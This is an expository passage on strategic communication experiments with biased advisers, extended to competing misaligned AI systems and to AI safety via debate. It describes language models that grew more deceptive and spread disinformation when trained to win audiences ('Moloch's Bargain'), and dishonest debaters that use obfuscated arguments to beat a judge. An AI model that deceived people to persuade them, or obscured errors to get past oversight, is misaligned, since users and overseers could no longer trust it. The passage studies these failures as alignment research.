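Battaglini and colleagues suggest that a principal who hears one report tends to follow it, but one who hears two conflicting reports may ignore both and choose 50, as she would have without advice. They call this the *confusion effect*. With two advisers, principals chose a number within half a point of 50 in 4 percent of rounds at low bias and 11 percent at high bias. They did this less often with one adviser, although the difference was significant only at high bias. The confusion effect can explain only part of the result, because in about nine rounds out of ten principals chose some other number, usually one near the average of the two reports.

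Choosing 50 was sometimes reasonable. At high bias, the two reports were 75 points apart on average. Some first advisers reported 100 when the true number was only a little above 20, and some second advisers reported 0 when it was almost 70. The advisers revealed so little in those rounds that a principal who heard 100 and 0 could infer only that the true number was somewhere in a wide middle range, so 50 was about the best she could do.

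Averaging the two reports rewards exaggeration, though it seems reasonable because the truth lay between them in more than 95 percent of rounds. Suppose the homeowner always averages her two figures, and the roof needs $4,000 of work. If the assessor says $4,000, the roofer can get the $5,000 job he wants by saying $6,000. Once the assessor expects that, he says zero, which would bring the order down to the $3,000 he wants. The roofer then says $10,000. The assessor can't go below zero, so the two men end up at opposite ends of the scale and the homeowner orders $5,000.

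In *The limited value of a second opinion*, Minozzi and Woon (2019) had advisers speak in turn and varied their number, how biased they were, and whether their biases were in the same direction. Principals did no better with two advisers than with one, whatever the combination of biases. This contradicts Krishna and Morgan's prediction that an opposed second adviser helps, but agrees with their prediction that a like-minded one does not.

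Minozzi and Woon found that principals recognized the exaggeration and corrected for it, so confusion doesn't explain this result. They also found that principals extracted the same amount of information in every condition, which was more than the theory predicts. The advisers seem to have simply added something to the truth in the direction they favoured. A principal who knows roughly how much a single adviser adds can subtract it, so she gains little from a second report.

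It is harder to subtract the exaggeration when she doesn't know how biased the advisers are. In Minozzi and Woon's *Lying Aversion, Lobbying, and Context in a Strategic Communication Experiment* (2012), the true number lay between −100 and 100. One adviser always leaned left and the other right, but the size of each one's bias changed every round, from 0 to 50 points, and only he knew it. Some students read neutral instructions, while others read that they were lobbyists advising a legislator. In the early rounds, the lobbyists' exaggeration responded more strongly to their biases than the other students' did. By the end of the session, after 24 to 32 rounds, both groups were exaggerating persistently. Minozzi and Woon concluded that competition crowds out people's reluctance to lie.

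Minozzi and Woon (2016), in *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, also studied private biases and found that exaggeration grew over time until communication broke down. Even so, advisers exaggerated less than would have been best for them, and responded too little to their own biases and their opponents' past behavior. Some of the honesty in these experiments may therefore come from inexperience, so a principal who consults the same kind of rivals for years without knowing how biased they are shouldn't rely on that honesty.

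### Two issues at once

Experiments with two issues give more support to the theory, especially when the problem is simple. In *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Lai, Lim and Wang, 2015), 492 people in Taiwan played games in which the right decision was either left or right and either up or down. The principal chose one of the four combinations, so a random guess would be right 25 percent of the time. No adviser had the same favourite choice as the principal, but if one adviser told the truth about up and down, the other did best to tell the truth about left and right.

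In the first pair of games, principals made the right decision 39 percent of the time with one adviser and 48 percent with two. In the second pair, the figures were 45 and 73 percent. Both improvements were significant. In equilibrium, principals would be right 50 percent of the time with one adviser and 100 percent with two. Accuracy with one adviser was below that prediction, so lone advisers did not overcommunicate here, which left more room for a second adviser to improve decisions.

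The two pairs differ in how much each adviser has to trust the other. In the second pair, an adviser gains by telling the truth about his own issue whether or not his colleague is honest. In some states of the first pair, he gains from honesty only if he thinks his colleague is honest with a probability of at least 9/13, or about 69 percent. Advisers told the truth less often in exactly those states, and many recommended their own favourite decision instead. The principals did not reliably punish them for it.

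Lai and colleagues then let one adviser say only "left" or "right" and the other only "up" or "down". The share of correct decisions in the first game rose from 48 to 84 percent. Principals nearly always followed the advice, since answers to two different questions can't contradict each other. The homeowner did the same when she asked the roofer only for the total and the builder only for the roof figure.

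The improvement disappeared when the two answers could describe an impossible state. In another game, "right" and "down" could never both be true, so a principal who heard them knew that at least one adviser had lied. Full revelation then requires her to respond with "left, up" at least 80 percent of the time, because neither adviser likes that outcome. But "left, up" could be true only if both reports were wrong, and principals did not respond that way. Advisers reported accurately and the principal made the right decision in 50 percent of rounds, compared with 84 percent in the same game without an impossible state.

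### A mistake in combining advice

Vespa and Wilson (2016), in *Communication with multiple senders*, gave principals a much harder task. The true state was a pair of points on two circles, each marked in degrees, so there were 129,600 possibilities. Because a circle has no edges, the reports couldn't describe an impossible state. The 249 participants in New York played both expert and principal, and each expert's ideal was about 60 degrees from the principal's.

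In the easiest version, each expert was unbiased on one circle, so the principal could follow the first expert on one and the second on the other. In the last five rounds, 58 of 240 decisions, just under a quarter, were exactly right. Principals averaged 77 on a scale where 0 is no better than having no advice and 100 is exactly right.

Vespa and Wilson then rotated the biases so that each expert was biased on both circles. In theory this makes no difference, because the principal can still work out the truth by combining the reports. But the average score fell to 56 with a partial rotation and 39 with a full one. Only one of 665 decisions was exactly right.

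An example illustrates what the principals missed. Suppose a house needs $3,000 of work on the roof and $5,000 on the walls, or (3, 5) in thousands of dollars. A plasterer wants to shift money from the roof to the walls, while a builder wants to increase spending on both by the same amount. The plasterer understates the roof work by $2,000 and overstates the wall work by $2,000, reporting (1, 7). The builder overstates both by $3,000, reporting (6, 8).

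The homeowner doesn't know that the men exaggerate by 2 and 3, but she can work it out. They push the roof figure in opposite directions, so the gap between 1 and 6 is the sum of their exaggerations, 5. They push the wall figure in the same direction, so the gap between 7 and 8 is the difference between their exaggerations, 1. The exaggerations must therefore be 2 and 3, and the house must need (3, 5).

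The principals in the experiment treated each issue separately. When the experts were biased in opposite directions, most principals averaged their reports, giving more weight to the less biased expert. When both were biased in the same direction, most took the less exaggerated report and subtracted a fixed amount, often about the size of the smaller bias. A homeowner who did this would average 1 and 6 to get 3.5 for the roof, then subtract 1 from 7 to get 6 for the walls. She would overspend by $1,500 in total.

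These rules work well in the easiest version because a principal can put all the weight on an unbiased expert and so adopt that expert's report. About half of the principals in that version did almost exactly this. Some of the others gave the two experts nearly equal weight, even though they knew that one had no reason to mislead them on that circle.

### Lawyers, jurors and hired experts

The argument for paid advocates is about how hard people search for facts, which none of these experiments measured. In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973), law students investigated a case by buying facts, either for one side or as neutral investigators. The advocates searched harder than the neutral investigators mainly when the first facts went against their client.

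This supports part of Dewatripont and Tirole's argument, since an advocate with a weak case keeps looking when a neutral investigator might consider the matter settled. But the side with the weaker case searched harder for helpful facts than the other side did, so the evidence presented looked more evenly balanced than the full set of facts. A judge who just counted the facts on each side would have thought the case was closer than it was.

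Which procedure uncovers more also depends on who has access to the evidence. Block, Parker and colleagues (2000), in *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*, compared an adversarial procedure, in which the parties led the questioning, with one in which a judge did. The judge-led procedure revealed more when only the party with something to hide knew the damaging fact, but the adversarial procedure revealed more when the opponent also had some information about it. This matches Milgrom and Roberts's condition that unsophisticated principals need someone both willing and able to correct the mistake.

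In most of the laboratory games, the advisers couldn't explain themselves. According to *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, experimenters usually limit messages to literal statements of the hidden information, such as a number. In *Competition in the Courtroom*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2009) had subjects answer mathematics problems after hearing from two experts with conflicting interests. Competition between the experts did not by itself bring the less able subjects up to the level of the more able ones. The gap closed when the experts faced a penalty for lying or a threat that someone would verify their statements, and the results were similar when the experts exchanged reasons for their answers. With a penalty or a threat of verification, the exchange is no longer cheap talk, so this fits the theory better than it fits the hope that jurors can judge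 between two bare assertions.

Experts may also become biased because of the side that hires them. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders' files, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The prosecution group tended to give higher risk scores, by as much as 0.85 standard deviations. Since the researchers assigned the sides at random, the difference can't be due to lawyers choosing experts who already agreed with them. Most of the models treat an expert's bias as fixed before the principal consults him, but here hiring experts for opposing sides created some of the bias.

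### Was it the experts or the principal?

Vespa and Wilson's results help separate the loss from treating the issues separately from the loss due to other mistakes. With fully rotated biases, a principal who read the experts' reports as the theory recommends would have scored 72. One who treated the issues separately, but as well as possible, would have scored 59. Principals actually averaged 39.

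| Source of the shortfall from 100 | Partial rotation | Full rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' reports were too inconsistent | 19 points | 28 points |
| Principals treated the issues separately | 6 points | 13 points |
| Principals made other errors on each issue | 19 points | 20 points |

The principals were therefore responsible for slightly more than half of the loss in both versions, but their failure to connect the two issues accounted for less than half of that share. The circles probably caused some of the other errors. With full rotation, principals chose a point on the wrong side of the circle in 28 percent of rounds.

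On a single issue, more of the fault lies with the experts. When their bias was high, they exaggerated so much that even a perfect reasoner could have learned little from many pairs of reports. The principals contributed by averaging the reports, which made exaggeration worthwhile. For full revelation, they would have had to respond to disagreement with a decision that neither expert wanted, and Battaglini and colleagues found no sign that they did.

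Predictions held up best when the principal's task was simple. She learned less when the advisers' biases were larger, and two advisers helped when each had his own question to answer. Predictions failed when she had to draw an elaborate inference from a contradiction between the advisers, or respond to one in an unnatural way. When Lai and colleagues limited each adviser to one question, principals made far better decisions without having to reason any better, because the advisers could no longer contradict each other.

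## When does competition between misaligned AI systems serve the user?

In those experiments the researchers decided who could say what. Users of AI systems seldom have that power, because companies decide how their systems behave before anyone uses them. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) asked whether competition between companies can give a user what a perfectly aligned system would, even if every system on the market is misaligned.

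In their model, each provider commits in advance to a *conversation rule*, which fixes how its system will respond to the user given what the system knows. Releasing a trained system is one such commitment. The user knows the rules, at least from experience. She consults the systems, draws the correct conclusions from what they tell her, and makes the decision that is best for her.

Unlike the roofer, a provider commits to a policy before the case arises, so economists would call this *Bayesian persuasion* rather than cheap talk.

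### One drug maker's system

Suppose a doctor must prescribe drug A or drug B. Six patients in ten need A and four need B. She can't tell which drug a patient needs, but an AI system can. The right drug is worth 10 points to the patient and the wrong one is worth 0, and she cares only about the patient. Without advice, she prescribes A to everyone and averages 6 points per patient.

The maker of drug B now offers her a diagnostic system. The system counts the patient's points as she does, but it also gains 6 points when she prescribes B and loses 6 when she prescribes A. Even when a patient needs A, the system gets more points if she prescribes B (0 + 6 = 6) than if she prescribes A (10 − 6 = 4).

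If the system recommended B for everyone, she would ignore it. So the maker designs it to recommend B for every patient who needs B and for two-thirds of those who need A. Half of the patients who get that recommendation need B, so she has no reason to refuse it, and we assume she follows the system when both drugs are equally likely to be right. She still averages 6 points, the same as without the system, even though the system can identify the right drug for every patient and she knows exactly how its advice is slanted.

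Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, studied a single misaligned adviser. The user must answer several yes-or-no questions and wants as many right answers as possible, while the adviser wants as many yeses as possible. They proved that if the adviser pursues its own goal optimally, the user gets at most one and a half times as many right answers as she would without advice. If the facts are independent of each other, the advice doesn't help her at all.

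To see why, suppose each right answer earns one point and each yes earns another. A question can earn two points if its true answer is yes, but only one if it is no. The total is therefore limited, so the more yeses the adviser gets, the fewer right answers the user can get. If the facts are independent, the adviser can slant each answer as far as the user will tolerate, as the maker of B does. If the facts are linked, it can't always do this, because what it reveals about one fact also changes her beliefs about the others. In a six-question example by Yachbes and Tardos, she averages 3.9 right answers instead of 3.1, whereas an aligned adviser would have given her all six.

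### A rival with the opposite stake

The maker of drug A now offers a system too. It gains 6 points when the doctor prescribes A and loses 6 when she prescribes B.

| What the doctor learns | Doctor's average | Maker of A | Maker of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| Only what B's slanted system tells her | 6 | 2.4 | 9.6 |
| The right drug for every patient | 10 | 11.2 | 8.8 |

If the doctor learns nothing, the maker of B can gain 8.8 points by offering an honest system. If she hears only B's slanted system, the maker of A can gain 8.8 points by offering an honest one. In every row, the makers' average payoff equals the doctor's, because their stakes in the sale cancel out. Any change that helps her must therefore help at least one of them, so no outcome that gives her less than 10 points can be an equilibrium.

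Collina and colleagues call the general requirement approximate market alignment. It is a *convex hull condition*, meaning that some weighted average of the providers' aims comes close to the user's own. Let u(a, y) be the user's payoff from decision a in state y, and let U₁ to U_k be the payoffs of the k providers. There must be weights w₁ to w_k, none negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that, for every decision and every state,

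| w₁U₁(a, y) + … + w_kU_k(a, y) + c − u(a, y) | ≤ ε.

The number ε measures how far the best weighted average is from the user's aims. For the two drug makers, weights of ½ each make ε zero. The stakes don't have to be equal. If the maker of A stood to gain or lose 12 points and the maker of B only 6, weights of ⅓ and ⅔ would also make ε zero. A bias shared by both makers, such as a preference for prescribing some drug over none, would not cancel.

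Milgrom and Roberts used similar reasoning for a principal who wants to maximize the parties' combined welfare. The weights extend it to a user whose aims match a different weighting of their welfare. She doesn't need to know the weights, since they appear only in the proof, but without them she can't tell whether the condition holds for her.

The condition also requires the providers to care somewhat about what she cares about. If the two makers cared only about sales, their payoffs would sum to a constant, and no weighting would recover the patient's interest. Competition might still inform the doctor. Collina and colleagues cite a result by Ravindran and Cui in which advisers with exactly opposed aims reveal everything in every equilibrium. But in a standard model, that result holds only if every possible state has a different best decision.

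Cancelling commercial interests are one way to satisfy the condition. Another is for many developers to aim at the user's interests and miss in independent, random directions, so that their errors average out. Collina and colleagues show that this works with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of systems k satisfies

k > [ln(2 × decisions × states) − ln δ] / (2ε²).

With two drugs, two kinds of patient, payoffs between 0 and 1, and δ at 0.05, an ε of 0.1 requires 254 systems and an ε of 0.05 requires more than 1,000. The requirement grows slowly with the number of decisions and states, but it far exceeds the number of companies that train leading models. The formula gives a sufficient number, so fewer systems might be enough, especially with unequal weights.

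### Why no bad equilibrium survives

Let V be the user's average payoff from consulting a single, perfectly aligned system. Take any equilibrium, and suppose provider i alone replaces its system with the one an aligned provider would offer. The user could ignore all the other systems and get V, so she gets at least V if she responds optimally.

In equilibrium, no provider gains by making this switch:

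E[Uᵢ after the switch] ≤ E[Uᵢ in equilibrium], for every i.

The next step is to multiply each inequality by the provider's weight and add them up. This works only if the switch leads to the same outcome whoever makes it, since otherwise the inequalities would describe different outcomes. The outcome is the same if an aligned system can tell the user which decision is best. Once she knows that, she acts on it, whoever told her and whatever the other systems say. The sum is then

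E[ΣwᵢUᵢ after the switch] ≤ E[ΣwᵢUᵢ in equilibrium].

By the convex hull condition, ΣwᵢUᵢ is always within ε of u − c. The left side is therefore at least V − c − ε, and the right side is at most E[u in equilibrium] − c + ε. The constant cancels, which leaves

E[u in equilibrium] ≥ V − 2ε.

Under Theorem 1 of Collina and colleagues, if payoffs run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, the user loses at most 0.1 compared with using a perfectly aligned system.

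If the doctor's software could display only a one-word warning, an honest system might leave her unsure. Her decision would then depend on what the other system said, so the weighted-sum argument would no longer hold.

The proof depends from the start on the doctor's own competence. If she couldn't tell an honest system from a slanted one, an honest system wouldn't change her prescriptions, and neither maker would gain by offering one.

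The proof also considers only one switch at a time, so it doesn't exclude an agreement between the makers to change their systems together.

Finally, the makers have to take each other into account. Suppose each designed its system as if the doctor had no other adviser. The maker of A would tell her nothing, because she prescribes A anyway, and the maker of B would offer its slanted system. She would average 6 points even though the convex hull condition holds exactly. Collina and colleagues make this point with a prosecutor and a defense lawyer who ignore each other. The judge gets 5/3, the same as she would get by convicting everyone, while full information would give her 2. A prosecutor who noticed the defense lawyer's strategy could double his own payoff by disclosing everything.

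A good equilibrium exists even without the convex hull condition if systems can disclose all they know. When two providers' systems do this, neither provider can hide anything by changing its own system. The condition matters because it rules out the bad equilibria. In the cheap-talk models, by contrast, the homeowner and her advisers had to find the good equilibrium among several.

Cheap talk could return if providers stopped committing. The doctor would then learn nothing from two makers who each always wanted their own drug prescribed, as with the extremists on *Crossfire*. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that models without commitment may become more relevant as AI agents keep more memory and change over time.

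### Imperfect users and users who choose one system

An aligned system may be able to give the user only a good estimate of each option's value. When two options are nearly equal, a tiny difference in her estimates can reverse her decision, so the outcome could depend heavily on which provider switched to honesty.

Collina and colleagues solve this by making her choices probabilistic. She reports her current estimates honestly in each round of conversation, then chooses each option with a probability proportional to e^(λ × estimated value). Economists call this *quantal response* and use it to model people who make mistakes. With λ at 10, a doctor who values drug A at 0.6 and drug B at 0.4 prescribes A 88 percent of the time. Nearly equal estimates now produce nearly equal behavior, so it hardly matters which provider switched. By not always choosing the option she rates highest, she loses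 at most ln(number of options)/λ in expected value, or 0.07 with two drugs.

Her total loss is then at most the sum of 2ε, that cost, and a term for errors in her estimates. The guarantee also assumes that her information and the system's are substitutes, meaning each is less useful to someone who already has the other.

The estimation term shrinks very slowly. The paper's formulas require about 60 trillion rounds of conversation to guarantee with 90 percent probability that her estimates for two drugs are within 0.1 of the truth. Real conversations might reach that accuracy much sooner, but the theorem doesn't show that they do.

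The other variant is closer to how a hospital might buy software. The user tests all the systems, works out which would give her the best results on average, and uses only that one. In this variant, V is what an aligned system could achieve with the same limits on communication. If she were doing worse than V − 2ε, any provider that switched to the aligned system would win the contract. She would then hear only from that provider, so the outcome is the same whichever provider switches, even if no system can tell her exactly what is best. The rest of the proof still holds, and she again gets at least V − 2ε.

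In this variant, the losing providers still care about her decisions. The maker of B wants her to prescribe B even if she uses its rival's software. It wants the contract only so that it can influence what she prescribes.

### Does the condition hold for real models?

Collina and colleagues tested whether a weighted average of AI judgments can come closer to a target than the best single AI. In one test, a language model rated 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset while playing an ordinary person with common sense. Its ratings stood in for the user's values. The researchers then had another model rephrase the instructions in 100 ways, which produced 100 slightly different "AI personas", and collected ratings from each. A second test used another 100 personas and films from the MovieLens database, with the average ratings of real viewers as the target. The researchers fitted the weights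 on some items and measured the error on the rest.

With all 100 personas, the best weighted combination cut the mean squared error by about 52 percent on ETHICS compared with the best single persona. On MovieLens, it cut the error by about 71 percent when the weights had to add up to 1, and by about 75 percent when they only had to be non-negative. The non-negative fits gave weight to only about 18 personas on ETHICS and 26 on MovieLens. Results were similar with more varied personas, such as a utilitarian and a legal analyst, or fans of different film genres.

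A simple average did poorly, and on MovieLens it was worse than the best single persona. This counts against the idea that developers' errors are random and cancel out, because a simple average should then have worked well.

A third test used OpinionQA, which contains Americans' answers to opinion surveys and the answers of nine language models. The best non-negative combination of the models predicted individual people's answers better than the best single model did.

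These results are encouraging but indirect. None of the models tested was trying to influence anyone. The ETHICS personas were rewordings of the instructions that defined the target, so it isn't surprising that a mixture of them could reproduce it. The tests also measured average error, whereas the theorem requires a limit on the largest error over every decision and state. A mixture could predict most answers well and still be badly wrong about the one decision that a provider wants to influence.

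The researchers also simulated the contest for a single contract in three small games, each with five or six providers. Every provider began with the policy best for itself, and the user chose the one that served her best. The others then took turns making offers that were better both for her and for themselves, until none could make such an offer. Her payoff never fell below V − 2ε, as the theorem guarantees, and it was usually higher. Adding a second provider often brought a large part of the gain. The conference abstract of *Emergent Alignment via Competition* adds that competition does not always help when the convex hull condition fails. The providers in these games were tables of numbers, so the simulations don't show how companies or language models would behave.

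### One system for many users

A provider usually serves many people with different aims. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) compares providers that can adapt their systems to each user with providers that must offer everyone the same system.

Suppose two providers serve the same two clinics, which refer their patients elsewhere if they don't know the right treatment. Provider 1 gets 1 point if Clinic 1 chooses the right treatment and 2 points if Clinic 2 refers its patients elsewhere. Provider 2 gets the same payoffs with the clinics swapped. If both providers stay silent, each gets 2 points. If Provider 1 releases an informative system, both clinics use it, and Provider 1 gets only 1 point. Both staying silent is therefore an equilibrium, and neither clinic learns anything.

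With personalized systems, Provider 1 can inform Clinic 1 without informing Clinic 2, which raises Provider 1's payoff from 2 to 3. Provider 2 has the same reason to inform Clinic 2. Both clinics end up informed, and each provider's payoff is only 1. Collina and colleagues compare this to a classic result by Thisse and Vives, in which competing firms that can charge each customer a different price drive prices down to cost.

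They proved that, with personalization, every user does nearly as well in every equilibrium as she would with an aligned system that knows everything the providers know. The result requires that the providers' payoffs separate into a part for each user, and that each user's aims be close to a weighted combination of the parts that concern her. Existing users keep this guarantee when a new user arrives, whatever her aims. Without personalization, a new user can cause existing users to lose information, because a provider may withhold it from everyone to keep it from her.

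A single system for everyone is safe under a stronger condition. Each provider's aims must be close to a weighted combination of the users' own aims, at least one provider must give each user's aims some weight, and systems must be able to disclose all the information they have. A provider may then favor some users over others, but it never gains from a user's mistake.

In tests on OpinionQA that treated demographic groups as the users, the fitting error for this stronger condition was 30 to 40 percent larger. The condition also permits a loss of up to 2ε divided by the largest weight that any provider gives the user. With a single language model as provider, dividing by this weight increased the permitted loss for the worst-served group by a factor of about 7 for the best model and more than 10,000 for the worst. Adding one or two more models greatly reduced this factor.

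### Competing to be chosen

The providers in these theorems care about what users decide, but many companies care more about how many users they have. *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026) studies platforms that compete for the largest share of users by choosing which AI models to offer, while each user picks the platform that suits her best. It finds that adding platforms or models does not necessarily make users better off.

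For example, suppose 60 percent of users prefer model X and 40 percent prefer model Y. Two platforms will both offer X, because each then gets half the market, while a platform that offered Y would get only 40 percent. Users who prefer Y gain nothing from the second platform, even though everyone judges the products correctly.

Users who judge incorrectly can fare worse. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to win over an audience. In the sales task, a model read a real product description and wrote two pitches. Another language model played 20 customers, who chose between the pitches. One training method, *rejection fine-tuning*, taught the model to imitate the pitch that most customers preferred. The other, *text feedback*, also taught it to predict the customers' comments. A separate model then checked pitches for 1,024 new products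 against the product descriptions.

El and Zou report that a 6.3 percent increase in sales came with a 14.0 percent increase in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but they come from different training methods.

| Model and training method | Comparisons won against the untrained model | Misleading pitches before training | Misleading pitches after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
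| Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

The 14.0 percent increase is a rise from about 23 misleading pitches to about 27. Qwen's pitches became misleading more often but won hardly any more customers, so the sales results don't show that deception won customers.

The largest change was in social media posts based on news articles. Under text feedback, Qwen's share of posts with disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 percent, and it won 57.5 percent of comparisons. One post said that 80 people had died in a bombing that had killed at least 78. But Llama's share fell from 7.78 to 5.53 percent with the same training. In election messages, disinformation rose by 22 to 27 percent for both models. When El and Zou repeated the study with customers and voters described only by demographic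 traits, misleading pitches and populist rhetoric still increased, but election disinformation did not change on average. The harm was therefore uneven, but it appeared even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

The simulated customers differ from the user in Collina and colleagues' theorems mainly in what they know. They saw only two pitches, with no product description to compare them with, and never found out whether a claim was true. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the description didn't mention. A user in the theorems would know how often that model invents materials and would discount the claim accordingly, so the provider would gain nothing by training the model to make it.

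The models' reward also differs, because it depended only on being chosen. Both pitches were for the same product, so the customer would receive the same thing either way. As with drug makers who care only about sales, no weighted average of such rewards reflects the customer's interest.

A doctor who picks one system after a trial could therefore end up in either situation. If she compares how many patients recovered, a maker can win her over only by helping her patients. If she instead picks the system with the explanations she finds most convincing, she rewards persuasiveness, as the simulated customers did.

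El and Zou also tested Llama's pitches on people, who preferred the trained model's version in 56.2 percent of 925 comparisons. This shows that the training worked on human buyers, but it doesn't show whether those buyers would have penalized an invented detail. El and Zou suggest that real users might, since they can draw on outside knowledge.

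## Do debates between AI systems help a judge who knows less?

El and Zou's simulated customers read two pitches for the same product, but neither pitch commented on the other. If the second system had been rewarded for finding errors in the first one's pitch, it could have pointed out that the product description never mentioned silicone. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems through this kind of contest, called *debate*, in which two systems argue for rival answers to a question and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner.

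Each system first states its answer. The two then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which gave her the most true and useful information. That system wins and the other loses. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, a system can't keep winning with lies against an equally good opponent, so training both to win should make them honest.

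Suppose a woman asks two AI systems where to go on holiday. System A answers Alaska, and system B answers Bali, which is warmer. A objects that her passport won't arrive in time for Bali. B replies that an express service takes only two weeks. She doesn't need to hear every argument about either place, because each system raises its strongest objection to the other's case, and they continue until they reach a point she can settle herself.

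### Checking one number

Irving and colleagues' clearest example is counting prime numbers. There are six primes from 1 to 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose debater A says there are seven. The judge asks A to divide its count between the two halves of the range, and debater B chooses which half to dispute. They repeat this until a single number is left.

| Range in dispute | A's counts for the two halves | True counts | B disputes |
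|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 9 to 16 |
| 9 to 16 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 13 to 16 |
| 13 to 16 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 15 to 16 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

A's two new counts must add up to its previous claim, so whenever it divides a false count, at least one of the new counts is also false. The judge does a few additions and then checks whether 15 is prime. It is 3 × 5, so A loses. For a range of about a billion numbers, the systems would need 30 divisions, but the judge would still check only one number.

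### What a judge could decide in theory

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a *polynomial-time* procedure, H, meaning one whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. They worked out which yes-or-no questions H could decide with different amounts of help.

| Help the judge gets | The answer to question q is yes if | Class of questions |
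|---|---|---|
| None | H accepts q | P |
| One system offers an argument, x | H accepts some x | NP |
| A second system replies with y | some x survives every possible y | Σ₂P |
| The systems alternate for polynomially many turns | some x₀ exists such that, for every x₁, some x₂ exists such that … H accepts | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every yes-or-no question that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether Black wins a game of Go with a limited number of moves if both players play perfectly. The proof is short because computer scientists already knew that every PSPACE question can be written in the form shown in the last row, as a game in which one system plays to make H accept and the other plays to make H reject. With perfect play, the first system wins exactly when the answer is yes.

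The judge doesn't have to read the whole debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that the number of points she needs to inspect grows with the logarithm of the problem's size, so doubling the problem adds only a few more.

These theorems assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge applies H without mistakes. Irving and colleagues therefore present their result as an analogy. They worry that a human judge may accept a false statement because she already believes it, whatever the other debater argues.

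### Debaters and interested experts

The roofer cares how much work the homeowner orders, but a debater is rewarded in training only for winning, whatever the judge does with the answer. The debater can therefore choose its side, which the roofer can't. Irving and colleagues let both systems give the same answer, so neither has to lie. If the truth is easier to defend, both have a reason to choose it. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) offers some support, since the models it tested were most persuasive when they defended positions that matched their own beliefs.

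A debater that cares only about the verdict has no reason to be informative if the judge can't check anything. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) points out that such debates always have a babbling equilibrium, in which the debaters' arguments carry no information and the judge ignores them. Irving and colleagues remark that two systems can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin.

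Debate works for counting primes because the judge can check the last number herself. This makes debate closer to Lipman and Seppi's "believe unless refuted" rule than to cheap talk. But a debater may know that an answer is wrong and still be unable to refute it.

### Errors that neither side can find

In the example, B had the correct count for every range. Suppose instead that B has a formula for the total, but neither system can count the primes in smaller ranges. B can detect that A's answer is wrong but can only guess which half to dispute each time. If A's count is wrong about a single number in a billion, all 30 of B's guesses will be right in about one debate in a billion.

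Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) reported on debates between people about physics problems, such as what happens to a ball on a string. A dishonest debater could often win by deliberately using an *obfuscated argument*, a long argument with a few false steps. Both debaters know that its conclusion is wrong, but neither knows where the errors are.

A dishonest debater can support a false answer with a smaller claim that sounds natural and has about an even chance of being true, then support that claim in the same way, and so on. After enough repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false claims to support almost any answer.

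Barnes and Christiano illustrate the idea with RSA-2048, a very large number that is known to be the product of smaller primes, although nobody has published them. The honest debater proves that it has such factors by using a standard test. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X, so it has none at all. At least one of those claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which without finding the factors. (Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular example would defeat a debate, because a judge could learn that factoring is much harder than testing.)

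The judge can't solve the problem by rejecting every long argument that the other debater calls flawed, because a dishonest debater can also call a sound one flawed. Spot checks won't help much either. If one step in 1,000 is false and she checks ten at random, she will miss it 99 percent of the time.

The PSPACE guarantee therefore no longer holds when the debaters have limited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that the judge can essentially trust only what the honest debater could verify with the computing power it has. In their analogy, this reduces PSPACE to *MA*, the questions for which a single adviser could supply a complete proof that an efficient procedure could verify using random checks. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) calls obfuscated arguments the main way debate could fail to reach the same verdict as a full examination.

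### Putting a probability on each step

An earlier protocol avoided the problem by making the debaters write out the entire argument. For a large computer program, they would have to document why every part works. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the debate short but changes what the second system has to do.

The *prover* divides its claim into smaller claims. The *estimator* gives each one a probability of being true, but doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then has to pick one of these probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low. The debate continues in the same way on that smaller claim.

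In the argument that RSA-2048 has no factors, if the prover has chosen X so that either claim is equally likely to be the false one, the estimator can give both a probability of 50 percent. To win, the prover would have to show that one of these estimates is wrong, which it can't do without knowing where the factors are. The dishonest prover therefore loses because it can't locate an error, as the honest debater did in the older protocol.

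Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover while using comparable computing power. They also proved that an honest prover can win against any estimator, but only if it can divide its claim into smaller, solvable claims in a *stable* way, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't greatly affect whether the original claim is true.

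Suppose an argument depends on 20 independent steps, all of which must be true. If the estimator gives each step a 99 percent chance of being true, the conclusion has an 82 percent chance, but at 95 percent per step that falls to 36 percent. This argument is unstable, since an estimator's slight doubts about every step can defeat it even if every step is true. An argument that needs any three of five independent tests to be right is much more stable, because the same change in the estimates lowers its chance of being true only from 99.999 to 99.9 percent.

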